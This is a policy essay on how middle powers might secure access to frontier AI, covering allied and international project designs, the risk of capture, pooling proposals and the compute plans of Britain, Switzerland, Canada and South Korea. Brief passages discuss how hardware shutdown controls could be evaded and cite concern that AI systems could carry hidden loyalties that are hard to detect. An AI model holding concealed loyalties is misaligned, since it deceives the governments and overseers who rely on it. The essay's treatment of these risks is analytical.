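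These protections are weaker while a model is in use. Accelerators have to read the weights, so a host that already had a running copy might not need anyone's permission to unlock another. It could also disconnect a shutdown switch before its partners used it. Belfield's proposals for controlling chips include a more promising mechanism, in which the chips for a training run start only after all parties have cryptographically approved the job. A host that cut its connection to the partners could then not start a new run. But engineers would have to build this into the chips without making them much slower or more expensive, and it would not retrieve a model that the host had already trained.

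Intelsat's smaller members had leverage that these devices can only partly replace. A satellite telephone call needs a ground station at each end, and members could own and operate the stations on their own soil, so the United States could not run a worldwide service without them. A government that seized an AI data centre, by contrast, could use the model at home without help from abroad.

### Belfield's allied partnership

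Belfield doubts that the United States would accept formal voting rights for allies. He considers unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks each would risk deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. In the partnership he thinks most likely, the US government would make the final decisions after consulting the others.

The members of Belfield's proposed project would be the United States and allied democracies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and EU countries, together with companies that make chips, run cloud services or develop AI. He compares the project to the US-led F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and receive different levels of access. He rules out China because he thinks the risk of espionage would be unacceptable.

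The partnership would start with a pilot cluster and one frontier training run. If these went well, it would buy each new generation of chips, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership. Private developers could then join it or work on smaller models. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

Allies could use the finished models over the internet, or the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country. It could also sell them its older accelerators. Transferring the weights would be much better for a middle power, because a ministry could keep running a model on domestic machines if online access were cut off. The country would still depend on the partnership for the next model, and inspectors would watch for unauthorised copying.

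Belfield relies on "voice" and "exit" to stop the United States from acting alone. Allies could object and, if ignored, leave. Their departure could hurt the United States, since a Dutch company makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan manufactures the best chips. But Forethought points out that American dependence on these suppliers could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI. Allies would therefore have the most leverage while the project was being built and perhaps much less once it had succeeded. Britain and Canada had a similar experience with the Manhattan Project. They contributed research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

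### Is one project the best prize for a would-be ruler?

Belfield compares his partnership with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks them from 1, the best, to 3.

| | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe from accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
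| Hard for its operators to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are Belfield's judgements rather than measurements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The misuse ranking is the most relevant to capture, because his definition of misuse includes using AI to concentrate power or erode democracy from within. He ranks the allied project ahead because several governments would have to discuss its plans, its huge budget would attract public debate, and a leader would find it harder to start a secret training run.

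The obvious objection is that a single project would be easier for a would-be ruler to capture. With four leading companies, a ruler would have to win over or defeat four sets of managers and engineers, and any of the companies might expose the plot or use its own models to resist. A single project would put the best machines, models and researchers under one organisation. Belfield accepts that his partnership could reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, and that it would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts. But a ruler who had captured the US government would probably have neutralised both already.

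Concentration of power is also one of MacAskill's main hesitations about an international project, but he thinks a national project would be worse. He argues that governments that feared being disempowered by one another would insist on checks, and that a majority of democratic leaders are much less likely than any one of them to want a dictatorship.

To illustrate the second part of this argument, suppose nine leaders each have an independent one in ten chance of wanting to rule without limits. The chance that at least five of them want this is less than one in a thousand. If a single leader makes the decision, the chance is one in ten.

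But the calculation is based on all nine leaders having equal power. Under MacAskill's treaty, one of them would control 52 per cent of the equity and half of the machines, and could pass ordinary decisions without the rest. Belfield's partnership would give the same leader the final decision on everything. The protection therefore comes mainly from the decisions and keys that require several countries' agreement. The leaders' ambitions might not be independent either, because an authoritarian movement could win elections in several democracies at once.

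Whether an international project would make capture harder depends on what would happen without it. If Washington were about to merge its AI companies into a national programme, foreign governments with keys, inspectors and some of the machines would make capture harder. If the alternative were several competing companies under working courts, merging them might remove more protection than the allies could add. Anthropic's compliance with the June order is some evidence against relying on the companies to resist, but the order applied to only one company.

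*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes a way to share ownership without requiring a single project. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules that governments set, with shareholders from many countries, stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. The paper presents this as more practical than a project modelled on Intelsat or CERN, especially if AGI is near. Foreign shareholders would share in the profits, but they would have no more physical control over an American data centre than foreign governments with votes in a joint project.

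All three single-project designs would also limit what countries could keep in reserve outside the project. MAGIC would ban independent frontier training, Belfield's partnership could take the chips it requires, and MacAskill lists the right to buy accelerators as good as Nvidia's H100 among the benefits of membership. His project would also exclude countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade. These restrictions are meant to prevent a dangerous race, and they might succeed. But a faction that captured the project could use them to stop the countries that had agreed to them from building a rival.

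## Proposals for middle powers to pool frontier development

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to stop bargaining with great powers one at a time in *Davos 2026*, his January 2026 speech to the World Economic Forum (Carney, 2026). He argued that a country negotiating alone accepts what it is offered and competes with its neighbours to be the most accommodating. He said great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and he expected their allies to buy insurance. He wanted them to buy it together, because shared investments in resilience cost less than each country building its own defences.

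Carney's speech had one sentence on AI, which said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". In June a policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa complained that there had been little meaningful follow-up to the speech, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. At the G7 summit that same week, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. That coalition would mainly set standards, so he had not necessarily given up on middle powers building something of their own.

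Other proposals for pooling AI development leave out the United States. Members would not have to trust an American host, but they would have to find the money, chips and researchers themselves.

### The capability club

Shortly before the February 2026 AI summit in India, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, published *Capability club*, which asks the EU to start a club with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. In 2024 the United States and China released 73 leading models, and the rest of the world released 13. ECFR thinks middle powers need guaranteed access to such models. It considers a special relationship with either superpower risky, and says Washington has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

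The club has three pillars: AI development, infrastructure and sharing the benefits. Under the first, members would fund joint research into alternatives to today's models. ECFR cites experts who think the current approach may soon reach its limits, and suggests research into physical intelligence, meaning AI that can act in the material world through robots. Even a cheaper approach would probably improve with more computing power, so the second pillar is shared infrastructure. The EU would let partners use its gigafactories in return for a contribution and access to the partners' machines. Under the third, members would offer their AI to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese products.

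ECFR's proposal doesn't specify a budget, voting rule or site for the club. The EU would also have less computing capacity to trade than the proposal implies, since governments will buy at most about a third of a gigafactory's capacity. The bet on research has a weakness too, because if the club published a better method, American companies with far more accelerators could adopt it within months. To keep its advantage, the club would need to keep the breakthrough secret, or the method would have to depend on something the members have and the Americans lack, such as data from the members' factories.

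### Leicht's moonshot

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay on a joint frontier project, within days of the June order. He says that some readers may take it as a plan and others as proof that the plan would never work.

Leicht still prefers negotiated access to American systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the best outcome would be a division of labour in which American companies make the models and allies supply what the models need to be useful, such as advanced factories, industrial data and chip-making equipment. Each side would then have something to lose if the arrangement broke down.

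He thinks a state needs its own frontier system if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage over countries with slightly older ones, Washington is too erratic for mutual dependence to restrain it, and no alternative technical approach is about to catch up. He thinks the evidence increasingly supports the first two premises, though critics of a joint project, including Leicht, have disputed all three.

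The first premise depends on how fast the rest of the economy can turn discoveries into products. If a new product takes 24 months to reach the market, discovering the right material a few months early matters little. But if AI also runs the factories, the leader can build, test and improve sooner in every cycle, and a small lead may grow. Leicht fears that other countries could then become richer in absolute terms and still lose the ability to refuse American demands.

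Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years and need around 3 million accelerators of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. He called these figures guesses. All seven EU gigafactories at their full minimum size would have the equivalent of 600,000 of the older H100s. Leicht also expects the cost to rise by at least $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a budget could already be too small when governments approve it.

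The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more hopeful. Its blueprint projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. The cluster figure is about a twenty-fourth of Leicht's budget, but the two estimates cover different things, since a laboratory must also pay for staff, experiments and several generations of machines. In the blueprint's notes, the initiative cites another forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars for the cluster alone by 2028, and cautions that its own figures should be interpreted carefully.

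Leicht would copy the structure of an American AI company. Governments would commit their money irrevocably at the start and then largely leave the engineers alone. Each would appoint one technically knowledgeable liaison between its politicians and the laboratory. He expects none of this to happen, but would support it if governments became willing to pay and Washington either blocked access deals or stopped chips from reaching allied data centres.

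### What governments have funded

On 2 December 2026, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Its first phase is supposed to raise more than €1 billion in money, computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. Private partners have pledged €800 million of this over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

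The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million accelerator-hours a year. That is equivalent to about 11,400 accelerators running continuously, fewer than half the number in the German supercomputer JUPITER. Libnanews reports that the launch document does not name the sites or specify whether researchers could use many of the machines at once.

EFAI is close to ECFR's idea of a research bet, since its subjects include models of the physical world and new learning methods. A consortium of the participating states would own the non-profit laboratory, and more states could join. But AMD, an American chip company, is a founding partner, and the founders have not decided whether to publish model weights. A government could not count on EFAI's models if access were cut off unless it had its own copies.

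Germany is funding competing laboratories instead of a joint one. Its innovation agency, SPRIND, runs a €125 million programme for teams from across Europe, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). SPRIND offers each team up to €25 million and promises to help up to three winners raise as much as €1 billion each in 2028 (*What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*). Companies can also join forces without a treaty. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, presents the European expansion of Cohere, a Canadian company, as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese AI. Carney's government has since announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

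Larger sums are still only planned. WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reports that the EU wants a fund of up to €50 billion, to be shared among AI, quantum computing and other technologies. Even the whole fund would be little more than a tenth of Leicht's budget, though it would exceed the €30 billion to €35 billion that the Centre for Future Generations wanted for a CERN for AI. In November, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists warned EU leaders that any AI money left out of the 2028–2034 budget would not be available before 2035, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).

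### Building, bargaining or following

| Strategy | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Build a frontier system jointly | About $500 billion over four years, by Leicht's guess | Washington withholds chips, or too many members leave |
| Bargain for access | Data centres, security commitments and continued dependence | Washington would rather restrict a model than keep what its partners offer |
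| Follow at a distance | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run existing open models, or nearly the price of a frontier laboratory to train slightly weaker ones | A short lag becomes decisive, or developers stop releasing models that others can use or copy |

Leicht favours a bargain in which a country helps an American developer build a large data centre, perhaps a gigawatt within one to two years, and the developer promises to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. The developer might pay for the construction. None of the deals he discussed with 80,000 Hours yet includes that promise of equal access, and the Emirates had to bargain hard just to get chips.

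Leicht favors deals with companies because Washington can bring unrelated disputes into a deal between governments. He recalls that American negotiators brought up food safety standards during talks on a technology agreement with Britain. A developer with billions invested abroad would also have a reason to lobby against a ban. For restricted models such as Mythos 5, he thinks allies would also have to meet shared security standards, including limits on their firms' ties to China.

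He argues that the June episode would not have violated equal access, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. That understates the danger, since the order exempted Americans. A company that could check nationalities could have kept selling to Americans while cutting off every foreign customer, and its contracts abroad would not have overridden the order. Access can also shrink without an order. The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from Britain's official AI testers that summer, for the first time.

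In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that allies first combine their positions in the chip supply chain to demand access to American models, then use the same alliance to build a laboratory if that fails. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, while South Korea makes specialised memory and Japan makes other chip-making equipment. The blogger admits that ASML alone has given Europe almost no leverage, because Washington can retaliate over security, finance and trade. The plan depends on several countries being able to withstand pressure that one could not, which is untested.

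Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting…* proposes using such leverage to demand that a superintelligent American system refuse to help the United States disempower middle powers. This demand is more ambitious than a right to buy models and, unlike that right, addresses capture directly. But foreign governments would need to verify that the system would refuse, and Forethought has warned that hidden loyalties in AI could be very hard to detect.

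The cheapest way for a country to follow the frontier is to run models that others have released. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says these models trail closed ones by three months on some abilities and by more than six months overall. It expects the gap to widen if security agencies stop the release of dangerous models, and it notes that some "open" licences prohibit most military uses.

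Training an independent model that stays a few months behind is much more expensive. Leicht, in the same interview, says an independent follower must spend almost as much as a leader and never has the best product to sell. A follower that imitates the leaders' models can spend less, but only while it can see and query them. Leicht also doubts that Washington would welcome an allied lab that released strong open models, since terrorists could have the same capability four months after an American breakthrough and American companies would face a free competitor.

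A country can combine these strategies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend access guarantees, domestic inference, stored open models and pooled regional capacity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes concentrating on industrial AI, with governments promising to buy from one another's companies to give them revenue. Neither combination would give a country a frontier model if all outside access ended, but both would cost far less than Leicht's project and would leave countries with something useful if the alliance broke up.

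### Sites, leaders and staff

Leicht suggests Australia, Canada and Norway as good sites for the computing hardware. But Norway is among the countries he would offer looser cooperation instead of core membership, so a partial member might physically control much of the project. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, because researchers need to work in large groups. Most members would then depend on hardware in another country, as they would in a CERN for AI.

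It is also unclear who would lead. ECFR wants the EU to lead, some of the experts in Ottawa suggested Canada for a safety coalition, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues for Britain as a coordinator. The Oxford blueprint would let appointed managers run the laboratory under the members' oversight, and Leicht would give the managers more freedom. Delegating to managers might avoid the delays of the gigafactory programme, but it would leave a few executives and national representatives in charge of an extremely powerful system.

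The blueprint's case for recruitment is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count includes people who left their home countries years ago for jobs in California. High pay, enough computing power and a responsible mission might bring some of them back. They would also expect good tools, and Leicht notes that frontier laboratories now rely heavily on coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, the best of which are American. If the US government or the companies that make them withheld these agents, the new staff would fall further behind while they built their own.

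### Who would stay in

Leicht would like a coalition that includes the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, but he expects one made up of Canada, Australia, perhaps New Zealand, and as much of Europe as will join. Britain, Japan and South Korea depend on American security guarantees and may think they can get better terms alone. Without Japan and South Korea, the project would also lose much of the supply-chain leverage it would need to keep buying American chips. The remaining members would rely mainly on ASML for leverage.

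The United States could also offer members incentives to leave later. Leicht imagines it offering Britain huge data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. If each of seven members independently had a 90 per cent chance of staying for four years, the chance that all seven stayed would be 0.9^7, or 48 per cent. With three members, the chance would be 73 per cent, but the group would have far less money and leverage. Departures would probably not be independent, since the first would raise costs for the remaining members.

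Committing the money at the start protects the budget if a member leaves, but a departing host could still keep the machines, and a departing supplier could still give its equipment to the Americans. The United States might not oppose the project at first, though. Leicht thinks American officials could dismiss it as another doomed European attempt and allow the chip exports, and the machines would be running by the time the project looked dangerous.

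### Another competitor in the race

A successful laboratory would add a competitor to a race that many people already think is too fast. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that middle powers cannot seriously compete to build superintelligence and should instead bind themselves by treaty to prevent anyone from building it, even if the superpowers refuse to cooperate at first. The treaty is meant to spare them the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country sides with a superpower and hopes that its own sovereignty will survive the superpower's victory.

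EFAI is too small to affect how fast other developers move, but a $500 billion project might. American and Chinese developers could respond by shortening their safety tests, and spies would have another laboratory to steal from. If the coalition overtook everyone else, its own leaders could gain power that nobody could check.

Supporters can reply that middle powers currently have nothing to offer in exchange for restraint. In September, 22 leaders, including Carney and German chancellor Friedrich Merz, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and asked UN members to explore a new institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and that neither the United States nor China signed it. The adviser quoted by BetaKit thought that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen".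 A coalition with a competitive laboratory could offer to stop if the others stopped. It might also weaken the incentive to race, because the winner could no longer expect to be alone at the frontier.

That offer would be credible only if other countries believed that governments would switch the machines off after spending $500 billion. The founding treaty could require several members to approve every large training run and let outside inspectors check compliance. These controls would also make it harder for one member or executive to take over. But they would slow the laboratory down, and Leicht thinks it could catch up only if governments stayed out of its way.

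## National compute plans in Britain, Switzerland, Canada and South Korea

Britain, Switzerland, Canada and South Korea are paying for AI computers on their own soil without waiting for a joint project. A national computer doesn't require a treaty or depend on partners staying involved, but it has to fit one country's budget, and a single government controls it.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

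Britain's largest public AI machine is Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs with government money. It has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators and needs less than 5 MW of power, according to *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024). Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 130 to 180 MW and costs three to five billion dollars.

Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025. Together with Dawn, an older and much smaller machine in Cambridge, it forms the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers, companies and public bodies free computing time. Isambard-AI's designers rate it at over 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second). The University of Bristol's launch announcement, *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*, gives 23 exaFLOPS for the two machines together, which would leave about 2 for Dawn.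 The government gives a total of 21 exaFLOPS for the whole resource. By either figure, public AI capacity grew roughly tenfold when Isambard-AI opened.

These exaFLOPS figures are peak speeds for 8-bit numbers. They work out at nearly 3.9 million billion operations per second for each accelerator, close to the highest 8-bit figure Nvidia advertises for this generation of chip. Nvidia's figure assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. Developers training a large model can rarely rely on that, which halves the speed, and they often use 16-bit numbers, which halves it again. The exaFLOPS figures are useful for comparing similar machines but are a poor guide to how fast anyone could train a model.

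In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030. More than £1 billion of this would raise the AI Research Resource from 21 to 420 exaFLOPS. Up to £750 million would pay for a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), Keir Starmer wrote as prime minister that the £2 billion would expand capacity twentyfold, but the roadmap assigns only about half of it to that purpose.

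Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or nearly £11 million per exaFLOPS. At that price, another 399 exaFLOPS would cost about £4.3 billion, so the government is relying on the price falling by around three quarters. Newer chips will provide some of that saving because they are faster for the money, and some may come from how officials measure speed. The roadmap does not specify a number format for the 420 exaFLOPS, and using 4-bit speeds would make newer chips look better, as it does in the EU's gigafactory tender.

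Reaching 420 exaFLOPS would take about 109,000 accelerators like those in Isambard-AI, slightly more than the minimum for a large EU gigafactory. But the government plans to divide the capacity between several supercomputers and commercial cloud services. By January 2026 it had earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity and planned to make the Cambridge site six times more powerful that spring. The government admits in its roadmap that British data centres, public and private, are nowhere near the scale that frontier training requires.

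The Edinburgh supercomputer would add less computing power for AI than its price suggests, because it will divide its time between AI and other scientific work. It will replace ARCHER2, an ageing machine that scientists use mainly to simulate things such as weather and materials. Under the roadmap, it was due to open in early 2027 with enough power to rank among the five fastest supercomputers of 2025. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, describes a long argument between the Labour government and its predecessor over whether anyone had set aside the money for it.

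### What the British government wants the machines for

The roadmap sets out three routes to the AI Research Resource. Universities, companies and public bodies can apply for short projects. Scientists can compete for longer allocations in fields the government favours, such as nuclear fusion and medicine. The third route reserves capacity for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Each decides how to use its own share.

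Isambard-AI served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Researchers used it to study dementia, map air pollution and spot sick cows on video. Some built language models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. If every accelerator had run all year, the machine would have supplied about 48 million accelerator-hours, or at most 48,000 for the average project. That share is enough for much useful science, but not for training a large general-purpose model.

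London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated this first stage for the government and judged it a success. Salmon reports that around two fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion study estimates that each pound of public spending on AI computing returns six pounds. London Economics found that capacity had met demand during the period it examined, though it saw signs of strain as the Sovereign AI Unit began allocating computing time. The university, however, says that every call for access has attracted more demand than it could meet.

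A third study, by the consultancy Technopolis, tries to measure demand across the whole country. It estimates that Britain's AI computing now uses the equivalent of 33 to 40 billion hours a year on Nvidia H100 accelerators, and predicts 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimates that national facilities meet around 15 per cent of present demand. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 15 per cent of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion, which would take more than a hundred machines the size of Isambard-AI to supply. The 15 per cent comes from a survey that, Technopolis acknowledges, probably overrepresented users of the national facilities. The true public share of Britain's AI computing is likely to be far smaller.

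Fixed machines also fall behind newer ones quickly. On the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. When DSIT wrote the roadmap, most of Britain's public research computers were within 18 months of the end of their lives. The cause was age and a lack of steady replacement funding from past governments, not foreign interference. The roadmap promises regular replacement, which matters as much to a reserve as the first purchase.

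### What Britain means by sovereignty

DSIT rejects self-sufficiency as a goal. It defines sovereignty as the ability to act independently "where it matters most", by which it means directing computing power to national priorities, protecting sensitive data, and supporting research and public services on Britain's own terms. It wants the capacity to be in Britain and to serve national goals, but it would let private partners design, build and perhaps operate new machines as long as the state kept "strategic control".

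A machine run by a British university is less exposed to foreign orders than one run by an American cloud company, because the US government has no direct authority over the university's staff. A future private operator could change that, and the roadmap does not rule out a foreign one. Britain is more vulnerable when it needs new or replacement hardware. Nvidia, Intel, Dell and the computer maker HPE, all American, supplied the first two machines. DSIT wants to buy from a wider range of companies, but another American supplier would not help much if the US government restricted exports.

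The roadmap lists a partnership with Anthropic among the Sovereign AI Unit's first achievements and describes it as a way to gain a British "stake" in frontier AI. The partnership did not keep Anthropic's two newest models available in Britain when the June 2026 order was issued eleven months later.

On 8 June, four days before the order, Starmer announced a sovereign compute strategy and £1.1 billion for the chip industry (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan warned against relying entirely on technology built overseas (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The package included money for chip design in Edinburgh.

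The Sovereign AI Unit, the main vehicle for this policy, has up to £500 million and invests in start-ups. A separate £100 million scheme pays British AI companies to develop products for public services. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says that the unit's portfolio companies can receive up to a million accelerator-hours. That is equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for just under eight days. In November the unit joined the state-owned British Business Bank and private investors in a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a chip designer in London and Bristol. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* says the investment will reduce dependence on fragile overseas supply chains. Fractile could eventually give Britain an alternative to Nvidia's designs, but it would probably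 still need a foreign factory to make its most advanced chips.

The roadmap goes further than the EU's gigafactory rules on emergency access. It calls the AI Research Resource a national resource that the government will use to respond to urgent needs, including threats to public health and security. It doesn't rank the users who would want the machines then, or name anyone outside the government who could challenge the government's choice. The ministers who might misuse the resource would also decide who could use it. This is a small worry at 5 MW but would be a larger one at the scale of a private campus. The government hopes Britain will have several campuses of at least 500 MW by 2030, mostly built with private money.

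### What Switzerland trained on a public machine

Most governments that want a national model adapt one that somebody else has released to their own language. Woodward and Rogoyski say this costs only a few million dollars per model. Switzerland instead trained its model, Apertus, from scratch. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025.

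The centre's machine, Alps, has more than 10,000 accelerators of the same type as Isambard-AI's. Both machines mainly serve scientists. The technical report on Apertus describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 40 per cent of the text was in languages other than English, and it covered more than 1,800 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh.

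Training the larger version took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. A standard rule of thumb gives nearly the same result. Training needs about six operations for each parameter and each token, so

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rule leaves out some of the computing a model uses to relate words to one another, which accounts for most of the difference. By Belfield's estimate, GPT-4, which OpenAI released two and a half years before Apertus, took about three times as much computing. Even so, the Swiss training run was almost seven times as large as the largest run MAGIC would allow any country to attempt.

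The Apertus team used up to 4,096 accelerators and estimated that such a run takes about 90 days, including interruptions, or 8.8 million accelerator-hours. At the same efficiency, the run would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 68 days. The million hours available to a company backed by the Sovereign AI Unit would cover about a ninth of it. Britain has the hardware to train a model like Apertus but has chosen to divide it among a thousand projects.

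Dividing a training run's FLOP by a machine's advertised exaFLOPS greatly underestimates how long training will take. In the Swiss run, each accelerator averaged about 210 thousand billion operations a second over the 90 days, roughly an eighteenth of the 8-bit speed per accelerator in Isambard-AI's official rating. The Swiss team trained in 16-bit numbers, could not speed up the arithmetic by skipping zeros, and lost time to communication between chips and to interruptions. None of this suggests poor engineering.

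Before fine-tuning, the larger Apertus model scored about as well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning as the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and slightly below Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a Chinese model of similar size. It compared most favorably with other fully open models, especially on multilingual tests. It was well behind the best commercial models of its time, particularly in mathematics and programming. The leading models have since improved greatly, so Apertus is a poor substitute for anyone who needs a frontier model.

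The Swiss model is unusually well suited to serve as a reserve because its team published the weights, the training code, and the data or the means of reconstructing it. The team also honoured website owners' requests to keep their pages out of AI training, even for pages it had already collected. Other governments can store the model now, study how the team made it, and check for hidden behaviour more thoroughly than they could with weights alone. The published copies would survive the loss of the Alps supercomputer, but Alps runs on Nvidia accelerators, and Swiss engineers would eventually need new ones to train a successor.

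### Canada's public machines and private subsidies

Canada launched its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024 with up to C$2 billion. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, note that the strategy presents domestic infrastructure as the only way for the country to stay competitive. Only half of the money was for public machines:

| Part of the strategy | Maximum | Who controls the computing capacity |
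|---|---|---|
| Public supercomputing | C$1 billion | Public and research bodies |
| AI Compute Challenge | C$700 million | Companies that build or expand data centres |
| AI Compute Access Fund | C$300 million | Commercial providers, from which smaller companies buy time |

The public half included up to C$705 million for a new supercomputer and up to C$200 million to improve existing ones in the meantime. The other half would expand computing in Canada or make it cheaper for Canadian companies, but it would not give the state any machines to fall back on.

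The first large subsidy came in December 2024, when the government promised Cohere, a Canadian model developer, up to C$240 million to buy computing power from a new data centre in Canada. CoreWeave, an American cloud provider, was expected to operate the site. Canadian law applies to the building, but an American order to CoreWeave could reach the people running the machines. The arrangement helps Cohere compete and keeps its data in Canada, but as protection against a US cut-off it has the same weakness as the hypothetical hall with 20,000 accelerators.

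Yew and colleagues compare such arrangements with the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave American and British companies exclusive rights to produce oil in Middle Eastern countries. The governments kept their formal sovereignty while the companies ran the industry. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, but an AI company can build its data centre in almost any country with enough electricity, so the host has less bargaining power. Yew and colleagues also worry that companies selling "sovereign" products get to define what sovereignty means. Canada's First Nations defined it for themselves in 1998 by claiming ownership, control, access and possession of data about their people, and few commercial packages offer as much.

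The federal budget of November 2025 planned to spend C$925.6 million over five years on large public AI infrastructure. The government had already set aside C$800 million of this, so only C$125.6 million was new money on top of the original C$2 billion. Canada would still have to buy and build the new public machine.

The Carney government's more recent commitment of $1.6 billion to Cohere is nearly as large as the whole compute strategy. It could leave Canada with a domestic company able to train and maintain commercial models, which Britain's machines do not provide. But investing in a company gives the government only the rights in the contract. Canada would be better protected if the terms required Cohere to store its weights with a public body and let that body run them in an emergency.

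### South Korea's chips and its bargaining power

South Korea's totals are much larger than the other three countries', and most of the money is private. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 accelerators. About 50,000 of these, roughly a fifth, were for government-led projects. Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai would each receive up to 50,000, and the internet company Naver would get 60,000.

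That fifth would be nine times as many accelerators as Isambard-AI has. The government planned to provide much of it through Korean cloud companies, which would rent time to researchers and start-ups. A Korean operator is less exposed to orders from foreign governments than CoreWeave in Ontario, but Nvidia would supply both.

Samsung wanted its accelerators to help design and manufacture chips, and Hyundai wanted its own for self-driving cars, robots and factories. The Korean state could perhaps requisition them in an emergency, at great cost to the companies, but engineers would still have to connect machines in different places before using them for one large training run. Counting all 260,000 accelerators as sovereign compute would misrepresent who owns them and what they are used for.

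Korean investment announcements often also include chip factories, which should be counted separately. A new memory factory may cost more than a very large data centre, but it cannot train or run a model. It makes components, and most of those for AI are exported for use in accelerators that American companies design. Spending on such a factory adds nothing to Korea's computing capacity until someone buys the finished accelerators and brings them to Korea.

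Korea's memory factories, unlike public machines, give it leverage over the production of advanced accelerators. These processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips placed beside the processor to keep it supplied with data. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply, and the only other large producer is Micron, an American company. If Korea stopped exporting this memory, Nvidia could not quickly replace it. Britain, Switzerland and Canada have no comparable leverage.

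Carrying out the threat to withhold memory would also harm South Korea. Its companies would lose some of their most profitable sales, Micron would gain customers, and the United States could retaliate by withholding chip-making equipment or military support. Because withholding memory would affect only new accelerators, Korea's leverage, like that of the other chip suppliers, would be greatest while American companies were still expanding.

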